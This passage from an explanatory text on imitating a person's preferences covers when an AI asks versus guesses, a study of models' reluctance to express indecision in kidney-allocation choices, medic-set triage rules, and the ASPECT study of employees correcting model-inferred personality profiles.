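Here the expected harm of a wrong choice is 4.5 and the burden of asking is 1, so the AI should ask. If the chance of a wrong choice were 5 percent, the expected harm would be 0.5 and the AI should go ahead. The AI also adds each answer to the record, so it should need to ask less often over time. The rule works only if Hale has a preference, because otherwise neither choice is wrong and the question is wasted.

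Developers shouldn't rely on a language model to notice when a choice is uncertain. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several models the option of flipping a coin between two patients. The models rarely used it, although people were often undecided. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but they still didn't match people's uncertainty. Counting a person's past choices in similar cases is a more dependable way to tell when that person is uncertain.

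In an emergency, asking a question may do more harm than guessing wrong, because a medic with both hands on a wound can't answer and the delay harms the casualty. Developers can ask about such cases beforehand and let the medic set a rule, for example that the AI should treat the worse-hurt casualty first unless that person's chance of survival is below 10 percent. The medic can then test the rule on a few simulated cases and change it before anyone depends on it.

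### Letting people correct the target

People can also inspect the whole description that an AI uses to imitate them. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues tested this in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) with 20 employees of one organization. A language model read 90 days of each person's work messages and meeting transcripts, then rated the person on 92 statements about communication style, such as "I like to talk a lot". It also linked its ratings to examples. The employees rated themselves on the same statements and then compared the two sets of ratings.

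In 411 reviews of individual traits, the employees rejected the model's rating 142 times. They changed their own rating 73 times (about 18 percent of reviews), either to match the model's or to something in between. Some had forgotten how they behaved, and one had not realized how often they made colleagues laugh. Both the self-ratings and the model's ratings needed to be checked before use.

The employees also ranked three replies to imaginary work messages without knowing how the model had produced each one. If the replies were equally good, each kind would come first about 33 percent of the time.

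| What the model used to write the reply | Ranked first |
|---|---|
| Ratings inferred from behavior, with examples | 42.5% |
| No personal information | 32.5% |
| The employee's own trait ratings | 25.0% |

Tuning the AI to self-rated traits did no better than leaving it untuned, and may have done worse. The profile based on behavior did best, but it also included examples of what the person had said, so its advantage may come from the examples rather than from more accurate trait ratings. A fourth kind of reply, written from the examples alone, would have shown whether the ratings added anything.

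Shang and colleagues generated all the replies before the employees corrected their profiles, so the study doesn't show whether corrections improve an AI's behavior. Corrections could make it worse if people describe an ideal instead of their habits. One employee said their structured way of speaking was "not really who I am" but how they wanted to come across. For an AI that speaks at work on this person's behalf, the ideal may be the better target. For a medic, researchers could test a correction by having the AI decide new cases twice, once with the old target and once with the corrected one. The medic would then say which set of decisions they endorse, without knowing which target produced it.
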